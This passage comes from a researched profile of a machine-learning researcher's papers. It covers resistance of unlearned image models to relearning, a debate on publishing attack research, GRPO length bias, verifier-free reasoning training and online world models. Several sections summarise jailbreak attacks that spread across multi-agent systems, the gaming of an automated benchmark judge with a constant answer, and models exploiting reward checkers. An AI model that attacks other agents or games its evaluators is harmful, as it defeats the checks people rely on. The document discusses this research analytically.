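| Unlearning method | 100 steps, ordinary | 100 steps, meta-unlearning | 300 steps, ordinary | 300 steps, meta-unlearning |
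|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD (full model) | 56.3 | 26.1 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| SDD | 57.0 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| RECE | 19.7 | 10.6 | 22.5 | 13.4 |

Meta-unlearning slowed relearning in every case but did not prevent it, and with SDD the benefit was small. The damage to related concepts was also partly temporary. After one step of malicious training, a model asked for a picture of a woman produced nothing human, but by the twelfth step it was producing pictures of women again, at low quality.

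The method also helped when the further training used harmless images. After 300 steps, the ordinary ESD model produced nudity 14.8 percent of the time and the meta-unlearned one 5.6 percent. That could matter more in practice than resistance to a determined attacker, since many people adapt public models for harmless purposes. Image quality before any further training was about the same with and without the method. Meta-unlearning gave almost no extra protection against adversarial prompts, which succeeded 62.7 percent of the time against RECE with it and 64.8 percent without it.

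### Should researchers publish attacks?

Most of this research describes attacks, often with code that anyone can download. Sea AI Lab's *Trustworthy AI* page presents adversarial testing and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as ways to make models more reliable. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues wanted developers to examine vision-language models more thoroughly before deploying them, and Zheng and colleagues said they disclosed the weakness in benchmarks so that others would build better ones.

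Publishing this research can also help attackers. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that their method and code could enable users to compromise nearly all the agents in a system, and that no practical defence existed.

The lifelong alignment study offers evidence both for and against publishing attacks. Its attacker began with ten published papers and, before any training of its own, succeeded on 55 percent of requests against a model built to resist jailbreaks. Published attacks can evidently be turned into working ones with little human effort. But the same papers also produced the training data that reduced the success rate to 7 percent, and the defenders could not have used those papers if the earlier researchers had kept their work secret.

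The case for publishing seems strongest for the benchmark paper, because the people who run a benchmark can change it and the likely harm is a misleading ranking. The case is weaker for *Agent Smith* because its warning and containment condition would have been useful without the attack code, although other researchers would have found the results harder to check.

### Du's part in the work

Du regularly contributed to these papers but probably did not lead them. ML Anthology lists him third, fourth or fifth on each one, usually right after Pang. In machine learning, the first author normally does most of the hands-on work and the last is often a supervisor, but it is hard to tell what an author did from a place in the middle.

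The contribution notes give more detail about Pang's role than about Du's. According to the note in *Agent Smith*, Pang led the project and contributed equally with Gu and Zheng, interns at the lab whose order was decided by rolling dice. Du is fourth of the eight authors, with no special mark by his name. Pang also shares first authorship of the benchmark and meta-unlearning papers, and is the only corresponding author of the lifelong alignment paper.

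Du's role is clearest in the vision-language study, where he is third of seven authors and one of three corresponding authors, with Pang and Ngai-Man Cheung. Corresponding authors answer questions about a paper and often help direct the research, so Du may well have helped supervise Zhao, who was an intern at the time. None of these notes describes what Du did.

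## How much of his research is about safety, and what does he say his aims are?

About a third of Du's papers are on robustness or safety. He was already writing about robustness as a doctoral student, and he kept publishing on generative models alongside the attack papers. His publication list therefore doesn't show a move from generative models to jailbreaking, although *Agent Smith* can give that impression. Most of his newest papers are about reasoning.

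### The papers by subject and year

The table sorts the papers that ML Anthology listed under Du's name in July 2026. It counts 58 of the 62 distinct titles, leaving out the three by other people and a 2014 paper on database search that nothing firmly ties to him. Each paper counts once, in the first of these groups that fits:

1. Robustness and safety covers attacks, defences, privacy, unlearning and the gaming of benchmarks.
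2. Reinforcement learning (RL) and reasoning covers training on rewards or preferences, planning, and reasoning about text or video.
3. Generative models covers building or analysing models that produce data, apart from standard LLMs.
4. Other covers the rest, such as making LLMs faster or estimating which way an object in a picture is facing.

| Year | Robustness and safety | RL and reasoning | Generative models | Other | Total |
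|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018–2021 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2024 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| 2026 (to July) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 58 |

This order favours safety. For example, the 2023 paper on training classifiers with diffusion-generated images counts as robustness, although it is equally about generative models. A broader definition of safety could also include a 2024 paper on making image generators fairer. Even so, safety is well short of a majority, though it is the largest group. Jailbreaking is a small part of it, with only four titles mentioning jailbreaks, two from 2024 and two from 2025.

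None of the six papers from 2026 is about safety. Six papers are too few to show that Du has left the field, and conference dates lag behind the work. The 2026 paper on training without an answer checker was first released in May 2025, and at least three of the nine safety papers from 2025 had appeared in some form in 2024. The catalogue also lacks the 2026 paper by Qi and colleagues on limiting training updates. With it, five of the seven 2026 papers would be about RL and reasoning.

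Du's position in the author lists is a better guide to his priorities than the number of papers. Since 2023 he has been first, second or last author on five of the ten papers on generative models, five of the 14 on RL and reasoning, and none of the 16 on safety. Although much of what he published in Singapore was about safety, it was probably a smaller part of the research he led.

### His stated aims

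Du has described his interests in two ways on his homepage. In the earlier version, which a web index had stored by February 2026, he listed probabilistic learning and generative modelling first, and then trustworthy machine learning, "specifically studying and preventing malicious use of powerful generative models".

The version from April 2026 no longer mentions misuse. Du writes there that he wants to use probability and statistics to understand "what intelligence is and how it arises". He focuses particularly on developing generative models from first principles, to make them more capable and easier to interpret and control. Of the eight papers he selected, four are on generative modelling, two on reinforcement learning and two on reinforcement learning for language models. None is on jailbreaks, although the ones on memorisation and data attribution are relevant to copyright.

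He doesn't explain the change, which may only be in presentation. His undated Hugging Face page still lists his interests as "Generative Modeling & Trustworthy ML".

There is no known essay or interview in which Du discusses AI risk or governance, and his homepage lists none. One may exist in Chinese that is little known in English. His co-authored papers include warnings about particular weaknesses, but these do not establish his general position on AI risk, especially in papers where he was one of several middle authors.

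### How a training rule favoured long wrong answers

Du's later work is mostly about how language models learn to reason. Much of it started from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first training on worked examples. Its answers grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that some of the growth could come from a flaw in GRPO, the training algorithm. Du was sixth of the eight authors.

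For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely. Leaving aside the limit on large updates, each token in answer i has the weight

$$w_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

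where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. The corrected version, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions:

$$w_i^{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}}=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)$$

Suppose the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each wrong answer scores −1 before the division by length. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the first and −0.001 in the second. Training penalises each token of the long answer a tenth as much, so the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among right answers, GRPO favours short ones. Dr. GRPO gives every token in both wrong answers the same weight, −0.5.

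Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the division triples the scores, compared with only doubling them when half the answers are right.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

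In their comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the rewards were rising, so the bias explains only part of the growth. After the rewards levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its right ones about 5,000, but that gap is weak evidence of bias, since hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

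Liu and colleagues also questioned the "aha moment", when a model in training seems to discover how to check its own work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model already produced phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. For nearly half of the questions they examined, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers with such reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

They used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 27 hours on eight graphics processors. It scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, a record in March 2025 for a model of that size trained in this way. The test has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 13 and the best comparable model solved eight. Across five mathematics tests its lead was smaller, with an average of 51.4 percent against 48.0 for the next best model. The *Sea AI Lab* page on Hugging Face offers the model and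 two smaller ones for download.

The gain from reinforcement learning depends on the starting point. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 26.5 percent with its standard prompt format but 38.2 percent with the bare question. Of the roughly 25 points gained, about 12 therefore only made up for an unsuitable prompt, and about 13 improved on what the model could already do. A test on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that was weak at mathematics, suggests that earlier training also matters a lot. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average from 3.3 to 6.8 percent, but the model reached 20.7 percent when it had first trained on a large set of mathematical texts and solved problems.

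### Learning to reason without an answer checker

This kind of training needs a way to tell whether an answer is right. A simple program can check a number in mathematics, but in law or medicine a correct answer can take many forms. Researchers often have a second language model compare the answer with a reference. This takes extra memory, and the model in training may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, much as the benchmark study used a constant answer to exploit its judge.

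Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, removed the checker. Du is the last of the nine authors and the only corresponding author. It is the one paper in the catalogue that lists him last, so he probably supervised it. Their method, VeriFree, works as follows:

1. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, but stops before giving an answer.
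2. The training program adds the reference answer from the dataset.
3. It calculates how probable the model finds that answer after its own reasoning. This probability is the reward.
4. Training makes reasoning with a high reward more likely. It also trains the model to give the reference answer, with more weight when the reward is high.

If x is the question, z the reasoning and y\* the reference answer, the reward is

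$$R=\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x,z)$$

where π with the subscript θ is the model's probability. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the model has a 60 percent chance of giving the right answer. A checker would award 1 in 60 percent of attempts and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. VeriFree awards 0.6 every time. When only one answer counts as correct, the two methods therefore have the same goal, and Zhou and colleagues proved that VeriFree's training signal is never noisier.

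VeriFree differs from two earlier methods in the weighting in step 4. The earlier methods train the model on the reference answer with full weight, whatever the reasoning was. In an example from the paper, the reasoning ends with seven apples, but the right answer is six. The earlier methods would still train the model to write "6" after that reasoning, which would teach it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. With VeriFree, the example has little effect because the probability of "6" after that reasoning is low.

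Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many fields. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 59.8 to 67.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An otherwise similar model trained with a checker reached 65.9 percent. Across all three sizes, on both MMLU-Pro and a second test, SuperGPQA, the VeriFree models scored between 0.1 points below and 1.3 points above the models trained with a checker. This is a good result for a simpler method, but the small differences suggest that the checker worked reasonably well and that the models did not exploit it much.

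The 8-billion-parameter model also did about as well as Qwen's own reasoning version of the same model, which scored 66.9 percent with answers five times as long. When the researchers left all math questions out of the training data, VeriFree still improved the model's math results.

The evidence for "general reasoning" is narrower than the term suggests. All the reference answers in the training data were shorter than seven tokens, and the general tests were multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence about essays, legal advice or medical explanations. Accuracy also rose less in fields without simple checkers (5.9 points in law and 3.9 in health) than in mathematics (10.3 points).

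VeriFree also rewards only one wording of each answer. If the reference is "8/5", a model that would have written "1.6" gets little credit. Adding equivalent answers to the training data improved results slightly in a test on mathematics. The problem would probably be worse for longer answers, which people can phrase in many more ways.

### World models that don't forget

Du's papers on learning world models online are the closest to the work of AMI Labs, the start-up he has reportedly joined. Neural networks learn world models well from a fixed dataset, but an agent's experience keeps changing, and the networks tend to forget old situations as they learn new ones. The usual remedy is to store all past experience and keep retraining on it, which takes more memory and computation the longer the agent runs.

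Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, used a simpler model that can fit all its past experience at every step without storing it. The model turns each situation and action into a long list of features φ(x), and predicts the change y that follows as a weighted sum of them. The best weights after t steps are

$$W=A^{-1}B,\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top},\qquad B=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x_i)y_i^{\top}$$

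A and B are running sums, so the agent can add each new experience to them and then discard it. Old experience keeps its full influence because the agent never removes anything from the sums.

Recalculating all the weights at every step would be slow because a complex environment needs many features. The researchers therefore designed the features so that nearly all are zero at any one time. They project the input in random directions and record where it falls on a grid. On a scale marked 0, 1, 2 and 3, a value of 2.4 lies between 2 and 3, so only the features for those two marks are active. On a three-dimensional grid with ten divisions along each side, at most eight of 1,000 features are active. The agent updates only the weights for the active features, and the amount of computation per step stays the same however long it has been learning. In the experiments, these models processed each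 piece of data once and matched or beat neural networks trained on stored data.

The follow-up, *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), used the world model for planning. Du was third author. The paper builds on the observation that the physics of an agent's world stays the same when its tasks change. The agent keeps one world model for all tasks. It tries out many random sequences of actions in the model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and generates similar ones. After a few rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

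On tasks the researchers designed themselves, the agent learned new skills without losing old ones and did better than agents with neural world models. They also proved that its prediction errors stay close to those of the best fixed model in hindsight. The proof assumes that new experience lies ever closer to the average of what the agent has already seen. This is a demanding condition for an agent that keeps meeting new tasks, though the researchers call their assumptions mild. The agent also needs someone to supply the reward function for each task.

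AMI Labs also wants to use world models for planning, but on a much larger scale. According to EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, the company trains its models mainly on visual data. The models in Du's papers take in a short list of numbers, such as the positions of objects. A method based on a grid of features would be hard to extend to video, because the number of features needed grows very quickly with the complexity of the input.
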